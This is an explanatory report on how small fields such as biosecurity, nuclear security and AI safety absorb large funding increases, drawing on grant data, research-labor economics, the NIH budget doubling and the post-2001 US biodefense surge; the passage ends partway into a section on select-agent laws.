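# How quickly biosecurity, nuclear security and AI safety absorbed large philanthropic commitments

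## What does it mean for a field to absorb money?

A field absorbs money when it turns committed funds into staff, finished work and results within a stated period. Its absorptive capacity is how much more money it can use in that period before each extra dollar achieves much less. In a large field such as cancer research, one donor's giving rarely determines whether the field reaches that limit. In a small field, a single foundation can double or halve most organizations' income within a year or two, which is faster than people and institutions can adjust.

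Biosecurity, nuclear security and AI safety are small fields in this sense, and each has received a large amount of new money at least once. The United States government sharply raised its spending on defense against biological weapons after the 2001 attacks, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, later began funding academic biosecurity centers. The MacArthur Foundation put more than $100 million into nuclear policy starting in 2015 and then left the field. AI safety had few philanthropic backers a decade ago but has received money at a rising rate since 2021.

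### Three small fields

Biosecurity work aims to prevent disease outbreaks or limit their damage, whether they start naturally, through a laboratory accident or in a deliberate attack. Biologists, public health researchers, engineers and policy analysts do this work at universities, government agencies and nonprofits. Governments pay for most of it. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, an estimate from early 2024, puts United States government spending at $24.3 billion in 2023 and philanthropy worldwide at about $1 billion a year, with the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation as the largest givers. Only about 4% of the philanthropic money went to work aimed specifically at global catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and itself raises money for such work, argues that most government spending doesn't address the most extreme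 pandemics either.

Funders use "nuclear security" broadly, to cover preventing nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons and the theft of nuclear material. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) described a field of a few poorly funded grassroots groups, a small number of think tanks and research centers, and a handful of foundations. Alexandra Toma had led the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of those foundations. Private money in this field pays mostly for analysis and conversation. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy lists grants for applied research, unofficial dialogues between major powers, and training for experts who may later serve in government. Toma compared private giving of about $47 million a year with $63.4 billion a year from the United States government, which has to maintain a nuclear arsenal.

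AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, whether through misuse or because they act in ways their developers did not intend and cannot correct. Machine learning researchers, security engineers and policy analysts work on it in nonprofits, universities, AI companies and government institutes. Companies fund their own safety teams and governments fund their institutes, while independent groups depend heavily on philanthropy. Funders also pool their money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, combines over £27 million from AI companies, foundations and others, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants.

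### The funders and the sums

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It researches and recommends grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, as it began to work for a wider set of donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that by then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the total for 2025 alone at over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from other donors.

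MacArthur had funded work on global security since 1984. In 2015 it made nuclear policy one of its Big Bets, the foundation's name for large, time-limited programs with ambitious goals. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports funding of about $20 million a year from then on, followed by a $30 million closing program. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* confirmed that the foundation would leave the field when those last grants ended.

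The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which dates from 2019, is smaller and works differently. Part-time recommenders judge applications, and the donors pay the grants. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Manifund reports yearly totals of $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. About 86% of the 2025 total went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in 2026, so this fund and Coefficient Giving now both draw partly on Moskovitz's fortune.

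| Field | Period | Rough philanthropic spending per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, broadly defined | Early 2020s | $1 billion | Includes vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on pathogens |
| Biosecurity, catastrophic risks only | Early 2020s | $40 million | About $30 million came from Open Philanthropy |
| Nuclear security | As of 2022 | $47 million | About $15 million came from MacArthur |
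| AI safety | 2025 | $566 million | Sum of the funders that Manifund lists, with some double counting; about $409 million came from Coefficient Giving |

Two of these figures are already out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to that work, more than seven times the annual total Toma reported for all nuclear philanthropy.

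### One dollar, from promise to effect

People use "spending" to mean several different events. A commitment is a promise of money, an award grants it to a named recipient, and a disbursement pays it out. These events can happen years apart. Hiring, output and any effect on the world come after the payment.

A recent nuclear grant program shows the sequence. On April 22, 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a consortium of funders with $10.2 million for two years (Persbo and Seyle, *Reclaiming Relevance*, 2025). The money had a purpose but no recipients yet. The funders issued a request for proposals, a public call for applications to do the kind of work a funder wants to support, and received nearly 500 applications. On January 29, 2026, nine months after the first announcement, Carnegie named 12 projects that would share $5.44 million, about half of the original commitment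 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026).

One of those awards, of $600,000, went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a study of whether anyone could verify compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The money goes to the university, pays a researcher's salary and leads to a finished study, but it has an effect only if negotiators someday use the method. Longview describes such research as proposals put "on the shelf for when political windows open", and nobody can say when that will be.

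Money can be delayed at any of these points. The consortium needed time between commitment and award to sort through applications, and Longview counts over $68 million in promising proposals in the first round. This suggests the field could have absorbed more, though proposals are easy to write and don't prove that the applicants could have spent the money well.

An award can also fall through before it is paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its 2026 recommendations on September 30. According to Manifund, it withdrew one three days later because of the recipient's public statements. After payment, how fast an organization can use the money depends on how fast it can hire. Coefficient Giving says organizations need time to recruit and plan, so it values a dollar today more than a dollar in two years.

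Staff may then work for years with little to show for it. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy had not expanded its technical AI safety funding sooner partly because it was disappointed with the returns on past grants. Finished work can also stall. Inside Philanthropy reports that MacArthur's grantees developed credible policy proposals, but a 2021 evaluation found no path from them to the program's longer-term outcomes in the time allowed.

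Payment speed is the easiest of these things to observe, but it is a poor guide to the rest. A funder can pay out faster at any time by lowering its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million toward a new institute for mathematicians in AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Those 12 days measure how quickly the grantmaker acted, and the institute still had to recruit mathematicians.

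Coefficient Giving says its goal is progress, not moving money, and it treats the dollar totals as a proxy for the number of good opportunities it has found. The proxy works only while its standard for funding stays the same, which outsiders cannot check. Spending slowly also has drawbacks. Berger judged in hindsight that the roughly $50 million Open Philanthropy committed to technical AI safety research in 2024 was too small and came too late.

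### Five measures of absorption

The delay from commitment to payment is the number of months between a funder's promise and the arrival of the money. Many funders publish only the date of the award, which makes the delay look shorter than it was for the recipient.

The share of a grant that is net growth is (S − S₀) / G, where G is the grant, S is the recipient's spending over the grant period, and S₀ is the counterfactual, or what the recipient would have spent over the same period without the grant. The rest is substitution, meaning grant money that replaces other income and so adds no new work. S₀ can't be observed, so evaluators estimate it from earlier budgets or ask the recipient, who has reasons to give a flattering answer.

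Added staff per dollar measures the extra years of work that a grant pays for, again compared with what would have happened without it. The figure falls when specialists are scarce and new money raises their pay before it increases their number. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean the money was wasted. Coefficient Giving encourages some AI safety groups to budget more for computing power, and a group that spends a grant this way will score low on added staff.

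Output per dollar is the amount of finished work, such as published analyses, trained researchers or tested devices, relative to the money spent. In biosecurity, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) covers work as varied as low-cost air disinfection units, tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and advocacy for stockpiling respirators. Counting outputs is useful within one of these kinds of work, but comparing counts across them is not very meaningful.

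Survival after funding ends is the share of posts, programs and expertise still in place at a stated time after the last payment. Toma expected MacArthur's departure to cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", which would mean that much of what the foundation had paid for lasted only as long as the payments. Some work, such as a feasibility study, should end with its grant.

A hypothetical case shows how much these measures can differ. Two policy centers, Alder and Birch, are each promised a two-year grant of $1 million and receive all of it three months later. A researcher costs $200,000 a year at either center.

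One of Alder's regular donors sees the new grant and cuts its own gift by $300,000 a year, so Alder's spending rises by only $400,000 over the two years. Alder hires one researcher, who starts at once, writes two reports and leaves when the money runs out. Birch loses no other income and spends the full $1 million on three researchers. They start four months after the payment and work 20 months each, or five years in total. They are new to the subject and slower than Alder's researcher, and finish four reports among them. A year after the grant ends, other donors are paying for two of the three posts.

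| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from commitment to payment | 3 months | 3 months |
| Share of the grant that is net growth | 40% | 100% |
| Added years of staff work per $1 million | 2 | 5 |
| Added reports per $1 million | 2 | 4 |
| New posts that survive a year after the grant | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |

The two entries would look the same in a grants database. Birch seems a much better investment at the level of the center, but it may not be for the field. Suppose two of Birch's three recruits left jobs at another policy group that could not replace them. The field then gains about 1.7 years of work from Birch's grant, less than the two years it gains from Alder's. Alder's old donor may also have given the $600,000 it saved to another group in the same field. If so, the new grant replaced existing funding at Alder but led to growth elsewhere in the field. Anyone giving a figure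 for absorption therefore has to say whether it describes a single organization or the whole field.

### Limits of the evidence

Numbers from real programs are rarely this clean, and there are few programs to study: one government surge, one grantmaker's support for biosecurity centers, one foundation's nuclear program and an expansion in AI safety that is still under way. None had a randomly chosen control group of similar organizations that received no grants. Heavy funding also coincided with the anthrax letters, Covid-19 and the release of ChatGPT, which would have drawn people into these fields anyway.

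Most of the judgments come from the funders or from evaluators they hired. Even *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* was contract work for Open Philanthropy. It took about 40 hours and mixes grants awarded with grants paid. It gives roughly 70% confidence that its totals are right to within a factor of two or three, given its definition of biosecurity.

The effects of funding are hard to see. Coefficient Giving describes biosecurity as concerned with relatively unlikely events that could have global consequences, so decades may pass without such an event whether a program is good or useless. For this kind of work, the organization relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison than on formal cost-effectiveness estimates. In nuclear policy, events do happen, but it is hard to tell how much funders contributed to them. Toma notes that few politicians will admit that a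 campaign changed their vote on a treaty. Persbo and Seyle quote a former MacArthur vice president, who said of the end of the Cold War that many analysts thought private support "probably did not have a major impact".

Grant databases are also incomplete. Open Philanthropy's database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. By Berger's account, those donors supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million to a new research organization called Resolution. Manifund could not find the grant in the public database months after it was announced.

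The Peace and Security Funding Index counted $37 million for nuclear issues in 2018, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* (2022), cites $83.7 million for the same year from a related map of grants. Late additions to the map or a different treatment of multi-year grants might explain the gap. An apparent doubling of nuclear funding from one year to the next could therefore result solely from a difference in how grants are counted.

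## Why might extra money not buy proportionally more work?

A grant can buy proportionally less work even when it displaces no other income. Most spending on research and policy analysis goes to people, and where qualified people are scarce, employers with new grants bid against one another to hire them. Part of the money then raises the pay of people already in the field. Another part goes to recruiting, training and reorganizing, which cost more when an organization has to do them quickly.

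### How a budget divides between pay and staff

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, treats research spending as the number of scientists times their average pay. If the number is fixed, a subsidy can only raise pay. Any one firm can use a grant to hire more scientists, but firms cannot all do so at once. Romer estimates that raising United States research spending by 1% of national income, then about $100 billion a year, would take roughly 500,000 more workers, and asks where they would come from.

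In most fields the number is not completely fixed. The elasticity of staff supply, e, is the percentage by which the available staff grows when pay rises by 1%. It covers people who stay because of better pay as well as new recruits. With spending E, staff N, average pay w and a constant A:

E = N × w and N = A × w^e, so E = A × w^(1+e)

In logarithms, spending therefore grows 1 + e times as fast as pay, and staff grows e times as fast. Staff accounts for e/(1+e) of the growth in log spending, and pay accounts for the rest. If e is 0.5, staff accounts for a third, so doubling the budget increases staff by about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)) and pay by about 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)).

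| Supply elasticity e | Staff share of log growth | Extra staff when spending doubles | Extra pay when spending doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 68% | 19% |

The formula assumes that people are the only input. This is roughly true of university research, where Romer put equipment at 5% to 7% of spending, but not of an AI safety group that buys a lot of computing power.

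A doctorate takes years, so e is low at first. Prospective students may also not know what a field pays. Romer had an assistant request application material from 60 leading graduate programs in science and engineering. None gave its graduates' salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools did. Immigration raises e. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for United States citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 for foreigners.

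### Evidence on scientists' pay

The best-known test is the economist Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). It compared federal research spending with the wages that scientists and engineers reported in the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Much federal research money went to defense in those years, so the study could compare occupations that depended on it with others that did not. Pay rose with federal spending for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers.

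During the defense buildup of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% relative to national income. Goolsbee estimated, as Romer reports, that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. These raises are large for a spending increase of that size, but they don't give a value for e because physicists also had other employers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research subsidies may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without federal money also had to pay their scientists more, so the subsidies may have reduced private research.

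Later studies are more favorable to subsidies. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* found that subsidies for business research in a group of mostly rich countries raised research employment, and that spending rose roughly 20% to 30% more than employment did. If higher pay explains that whole gap, extra staff accounted for about 80% of the growth in spending, and e was between 3 and 5. But *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) found that when a tax break in the Netherlands covered a 10% larger share of researchers' wages, those wages rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run.

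*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) provides the strongest evidence against Goolsbee. It covers 26 industries across many countries and a large sample of French firms, and uses swings in defense budgets to separate the effect of public money from other causes of research growth. A 10% rise in public research funding led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research, whereas Goolsbee expected them to spend less. In French industries, the same rise increased research staff by about 3.9% and pay by only 0.1%. The international figures, about 1% for staff and 0.7% for pay, are simple correlations, and the estimates based on defense budgets were too imprecise to confirm them.

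Moretti and colleagues measured these changes one year after the funding, too soon for anyone to have trained as a scientist in response. They suggest that researchers moved in from other industries or countries. More funding can therefore bring more scientists into one industry even when the total number of scientists hardly changes.

A small philanthropic field is in a similar position to those industries. A biosecurity center can recruit from the much larger population of biologists without noticeably raising biologists' pay. People who already know the field and can lead a team are harder to find, and for them e may be close to zero. Whether recruiting from neighboring fields counts as a gain depends on how valuable the recruits' old work was.

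### The doubling of the National Institutes of Health budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and then almost stopped growing. In *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used this episode to study how a sudden funding increase affects a research workforce. The federal biodefense surge began while the NIH budget was still doubling.

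The budget grew by 76% after adjustment for consumer prices, but by 66% after adjustment for the prices of biomedical research, which include salaries. Research had therefore become about 6% more expensive relative to other goods. Staff numbers rose much less than the budget. The number of postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary training posts) grew by 18% in the biological sciences, and the number of senior life science faculty grew by 13%.

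Between 1997 and 2003 the NIH increased the number of new standard grants it awarded for scientists' own projects by 30%, from 3,476 to 4,526 a year. The average award grew by 59%, from $217,348 to $345,426. This closely resembles the split for e = 0.5, but a bigger grant may pay for another postdoc or new equipment as well as higher salaries. The figures show only that most of the growth went into the size of grants, so counting grants would have understated the growth.

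There is little sign that output rose in proportion to the money. Biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate, and biology and medicine's share of the country's scientific articles did not rise, even though their share of its basic research budget did. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that, without a counterfactual, they can't rule out that the money produced more and better science.

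*Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) compared scientists who won their first major NIH grant with similar scientists who had not yet won one, both before the doubling of the NIH budget and near its end. The sample included 14,547 people. With the larger budget, new grantees published 14% fewer papers over the next five years, and their papers drew 16% fewer citations and scored 9% lower on a measure of novelty. The best scientists accounted for most of the decline, apparently because they chose safer projects. These results are per grantee, and the NIH was also funding more people, so total output may still have risen.

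The squeeze on the NIH budget after 2003 did more obvious harm. By 2007 the budget had lost 10.9% of its purchasing power in biomedical research. Between 2003 and 2006, applications for new awards rose from 18,738 to 22,150 while the number of awards fell by 20%, so the success rate dropped from 24.2% to 16.3%. The NIH also lost 9% of the principal investigators in its own laboratories.

Scientists applied more often when their chances were worse. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model in which each scientist can use only one grant. Let p be the chance that a proposal succeeds, V the value of the grant and c the cost of writing a proposal. A second proposal helps only if the first one fails and the second succeeds, so it is worth writing when p(1 − p)V is greater than c. Suppose a grant is worth ten times the cost of a proposal. A star scientist with a 95% chance of success gains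 too little from a second proposal to justify writing it. If budget cuts reduce that chance to 70%, the second proposal is worth about twice what it costs. The scientist then writes two proposals instead of one, which leaves less time for research and for reviewing colleagues' proposals.

### Adjustment costs and the speed of growth

Adjustment costs are the costs of changing an organization's size, on top of the costs of running it at the new size. New staff need training, which takes time from the people who train them. Managers can supervise only so many recruits at once, and the same limit applies to funders hiring grantmakers. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that these costs rise more than proportionally with the speed of change, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one.

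Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year, and hiring n researchers in the same year costs a further $5,000 × n² in recruitment, training and lost time. With these invented numbers, the same total can buy different amounts of work, depending on how many researchers are hired each year.

| | One-year spike | Steady rise over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 30 people at once | 5 people each year |
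| Salaries | $6 million | $10 million |
| Adjustment costs | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | $10.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Years of work | 30 | 50 |

The steady plan buys two-thirds more work, though it takes longer. A grantee that receives all $10.5 million in the first year could follow the same plan if the funder lets it save what it doesn't spend right away. The loss therefore comes from having to spend quickly, which is more common with annual government budgets than with foundation grants.

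A five-year surge in funding also starts a good deal of work that will need money after the surge ends. Lerchenmueller notes that researchers seek at least one renewal for more than half of NIH project grants, bringing the total to at least eight to ten years of funding.

The training system faces a similar problem. A field of 100 researchers that loses 10% of them each year needs 10 recruits a year to stay the same size. To grow to 150 researchers in one year, it needs 60 recruits, and after that only 15 a year. If it instead grows by 10 researchers a year until it reaches 150, it never needs more than 24 recruits in a year. The faster growth requires training capacity for 60 people, most of which the field won't need after the first year.

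Young researchers bear much of this burden, because they enter during the boom and look for permanent posts after it. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger number in the 2000s to do so, although the imbalance between postdocs and jobs had been growing since well before the doubling. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account of their work in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes adding to each grant a reserve that universities would save and use to support researchers when budgets level off.

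Freeman and Van Reenen agree that a sudden increase is more efficient than gradual growth if most of the cost is fixed and irreversible, as with a single large facility. Their analysis leaves out most of the benefit of having results early, when later researchers can build on them. They argue that such gains must eventually diminish, but that does not settle how fast a young field should grow. A funder who expects the most important decisions within a few years may reasonably accept high adjustment costs.

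### Early money as an investment in capacity

The supply of specialists also takes time to respond to money. If the elasticity of supply, e, is 0.5 in the first year and 3 a decade later, the same doubled budget supports 26% more staff at first and 68% more in the end. High pay in the early years helps draw people in. An evaluator who looked only at the first year would report a poor return and miss most of the effect.

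After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, federal research money sharply raised American scientists' salaries, and more students then chose science. Romer credited government policy with creating computer science as an academic discipline in the 1960s, and judged that the known payoff was still growing 40 years later. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviewed about two decades of studies and found that public support tends to raise research investment, employment and productivity. Productivity gains can take a long time to appear, and the estimates become less certain the further an outcome is from the original spending.

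According to Forbes ASAP, Goolsbee accepts that subsidies can bring more people into science but calls raising everyone's salary a roundabout way to do it. Romer would rather fund training directly, through fellowships and grants to universities. This targets the limited supply of researchers, though trainees still need experienced supervisors. Freeman and Van Reenen add that a grant builds a researcher's skills as well as producing findings, and that a young researcher has more years to use those skills. They would therefore favor younger applicants over equally good older ones.

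Early grants to a new organization can be an investment in its later work. A research group's first grant may go largely to hiring a director, setting up accounts and learning which projects work. The second can then pay mostly for research. In a field with only a few organizations, a funder may be unable to spend well later without first paying for this early stage.

A slow start is a good investment only if the later money arrives and funders can use the people and organizations developed in the meantime. The NIH doubling produced trained researchers, but many of them were ready for their first independent grants just as the number of grants fell.

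## What happened when United States biodefense spending surged after 2001?

Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The federal government responded by rapidly expanding civilian biodefense, the protection of the general population against biological attack. It spent about $72 billion on this between 2001 and 2013, roughly 18 times what Open Philanthropy had helped give to all causes by November 2025.

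The surge shows how quickly universities, companies and laboratories react when funding for a small specialty suddenly multiplies. But the money came from the government, so the surge is only a partial guide to philanthropic grants and can't show how well a foundation would have spent the same sum. Congress sets budgets year by year, agencies must follow procurement law, and much of the money paid for vaccines, hospital preparations and buildings. The government also tightened security rules for dangerous microbes as it raised spending, so the effects of the money and the rules are hard to separate.

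### The budget from 2001 to 2013

The Department of Health and Human Services raised its biodefense funding from $294 million in 2001 to $2.9 billion in 2002, and then to about $4 billion a year, according to the federal chart *HHS Biodefense Funding*. The standard source for government-wide spending is a yearly series of analyses in the journal now called *Health Security*. Sell and Watson (2013) updated the series in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*. Both worked at a Baltimore policy center, now part of Johns Hopkins University, that had pressed for stronger biodefense before the 2001 attacks.

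| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefense ($ billion) | Project BioShield's share ($ billion) | Programs solely for biodefense, including BioShield ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 24.4 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 2006 | 5.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2007 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2008 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2009 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2010 | 5.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2011 | 5.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2012 | 5.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2013 (estimate) | 5.9 | 0 | 0.5 |

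The 2009 peak is an accounting effect, because the government booked in that year five years of funding for Project BioShield, which bought vaccines and drugs.

Only about 18% of the $72 billion went to programs solely for biodefense, such as air sensors for detecting an attack and research on anthrax and smallpox vaccines. The rest paid for work that also served general public health or security, including hospital preparedness and basic research on infectious disease. The amount biodefense absorbed therefore varies more than fivefold depending on whether these broader programs count. Much of the surge went into public health, a much larger field that already had staff and institutions. Sell and Watson left out programs only for pandemic influenza, programs only for soldiers, and general disaster programs that did not mention biodefense.

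After the surge, annual spending excluding BioShield stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion from 2006 to 2013, though inflation reduced what that could buy. Watson and Watson (2017) note in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* that Presidents Bush and Obama both supported the programs. But the 2014 budget proposal put support for state and local preparedness 30% below its 2002 level, and hospital preparedness 46% below its 2006 level.

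Early claims of success mostly described activity rather than results. The White House (2004) reported that one program was training almost 174,000 health professionals over two years, but that figure doesn't measure what they learned or how long they remembered it. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank, concluded that the first rapid increases had probably led to significant waste. CSBA's *Avoiding the Plague* recommended filling gaps by moving money between programs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that less than 2% of federal bioweapons-related funding from 2001 to 2008 went to efforts to stop states and terrorists from acquiring biological weapons.

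### How researchers responded

Most of the new research money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. NIAID's biodefense budget grew 38-fold in three years. The figures below come from its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The 2005 figures are an appropriation and estimates, and the 2003 budget excludes $371 million for buildings.

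| Fiscal year | Biodefense budget ($ million) | Biodefense project grants | Value of those grants ($ million) | Other project grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 42 | 95 | 27 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 190 | 46 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 491 | 205 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 741 | 477 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 887 | 484 | 3,280 |

Between 2001 and 2004, the number of biodefense project grants rose about eightfold and their total value about 18-fold. The average grant grew from roughly $280,000 to $640,000 a year, while the average for other NIAID projects grew from about $410,000 to $460,000. Work with dangerous microbes needs expensive laboratories and animals, which could explain the difference without higher pay or looser budgets. Project grants made up less than a third of the 2004 biodefense budget, as NIAID also paid for research centers, construction and vaccine development.

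Applicants arrived quickly enough that in 2004, after the surge, NIAID still rejected about three biodefense proposals for every one it funded. It funded 25.9% of biodefense applications and 23.5% of others. It is less clear whether the new applicants knew the subject. Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, reported worries that neither the people choosing grants nor those receiving them had enough experience. NIAID rejected an application from Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania, one of only two researchers in the country known to have worked on a true smallpox virus protein before the attacks. Reviewers may have had good reasons, so this single rejection is weak evidence that they lacked experience.

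NIAID announced eight regional research centers in September 2003, two years after the attacks. The center led by the University of Texas Medical Branch linked 22 institutions and expected $48 million over four and a half years, but its leader could confirm only $4.25 million for the first six months. Alfred Sommer, dean of the public health school at Johns Hopkins, predicted that the money would attract a few good scientists who would stay and many people who would contribute little and leave.

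### Laboratories without a national plan

Research on the most dangerous microbes requires high-containment laboratories. Biosafety level 3 laboratories handle agents such as anthrax that can cause deadly infections when inhaled. Level 4 laboratories handle agents such as Ebola, and workers there often wear sealed suits and shower before leaving.

The number of level 3 laboratories registered with the main federal regulator rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Universities had the largest increase, from 120 to 474. The number of people approved to handle listed microbes rose by only 24%, from 8,335 to 10,365, so the number of approved people per registered laboratory fell from about 20 to about 8. This ratio is crude because an owner could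 register either one room or a whole suite as a laboratory, but it suggests that space grew much faster than the trained workforce.

Construction was slow even after it was funded. NIAID funded 13 regional biosafety level 3 laboratories at universities, and six were operating by 2009. The country had seven working biosafety level 4 laboratories, two of them new since 2004, and was expected to have 13 once the planned ones opened.

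GAO found that each agency had judged its own needs and built what Congress would fund. More than seven years after the attacks, it could find no estimate of how many laboratories the country needed, or where. No agency knew the total number of level 3 laboratories, because those that did not handle listed microbes did not have to register. No agency could determine whether all this capacity was safe to operate. GAO reviewed four publicized incidents, and one lesson it drew was that some owners had not funded continuing maintenance, a cost that remains long after a construction grant ends.

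GAO accepted that some disorder was understandable in an emergency. But after safety lapses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, it found that there was still no federal body responsible for planning and overseeing high-containment laboratories, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

### The microbiologists' protest

In March 2005, *Science* published *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, addressed to the director of the NIH by Altman, Bassler and colleagues. The 758 signatories, who had received NIH grants or helped to award them, argued that biodefense was drawing money away from more important research. According to their figures, quoted by UCSF (2005), grants mentioning agents such as anthrax and plague had risen by 1,500% since 2001, while grants for model microbes unrelated to biodefense had fallen by 41%. Grants for some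 other bacteria had fallen by 27%, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*.

NIAID replied that biodefense money had come on top of its other funding, which had grown by more than 50% between 2000 and 2005. It said spending on tuberculosis research had doubled in four years, partly with biodefense money. The institute also criticized the signatories for comparing five years of grants with the following four years and four months, and for counting grants from only four review committees when between 21 and 30 were handling applications in bacterial physiology.

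The second period was eight months shorter than the first, so a constant flow of grants would seem to fall by 13%. Correcting for this reduces the reported declines of 27% and 41% to about 16% and 32%. The choice of committees is a more serious problem, because grants may have moved to committees that the signatories did not count.

NIAID's figures don't show whether biodefense spending displaced basic bacteriology. Its total for non-biodefense grants included AIDS and immunology, so basic bacteriology could have shrunk while the total grew. A chart of bacterial physiology grants showed a sharp rise but did not separate out biodefense work. Some of the apparent growth in biodefense was also relabeling. General microbiology funds had paid for work on anthrax and plague before 2003, and biodefense funds paid for it afterward. The biodefense money replaced existing funding for those projects,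 though it freed general funds for others.

NIAID had also diverted research money at least once. In 2003 the administration told it to develop and buy a new anthrax vaccine, but Congress removed the money intended for the purchase. NIAID found $233 million elsewhere over two years. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, told Birmingham that half of the 2003 share would come from the biodefense budget and half from AIDS and other research, while the 2004 share would come entirely from biodefense. NIAID freed the money by cutting six months from projects funded in 2003, which angered AIDS researchers.

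Fauci's main defense was that the administration had decided to spend the money on biodefense, and another department would have received it if the NIH had not. This is a good answer to the charge that biodefense emptied the NIH budget. It doesn't show that bacteriologists outside biodefense were unharmed, because the doubling of the NIH budget ended just as the surge peaked, and grants became harder to win everywhere. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 scientists at the NIH's own laboratories joined the protest. In *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, Miller compared the two sides' data and called the result "certainly not a clear picture".

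### Papers per dollar

Two laws, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, restricted work on "select agents", a list of microbes and toxins that could serve as weapons. Laboratories had to register, control access and keep detailed inventories, and the FBI checked their staff. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined whether the laws had harmed research. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not restrict, as a control.

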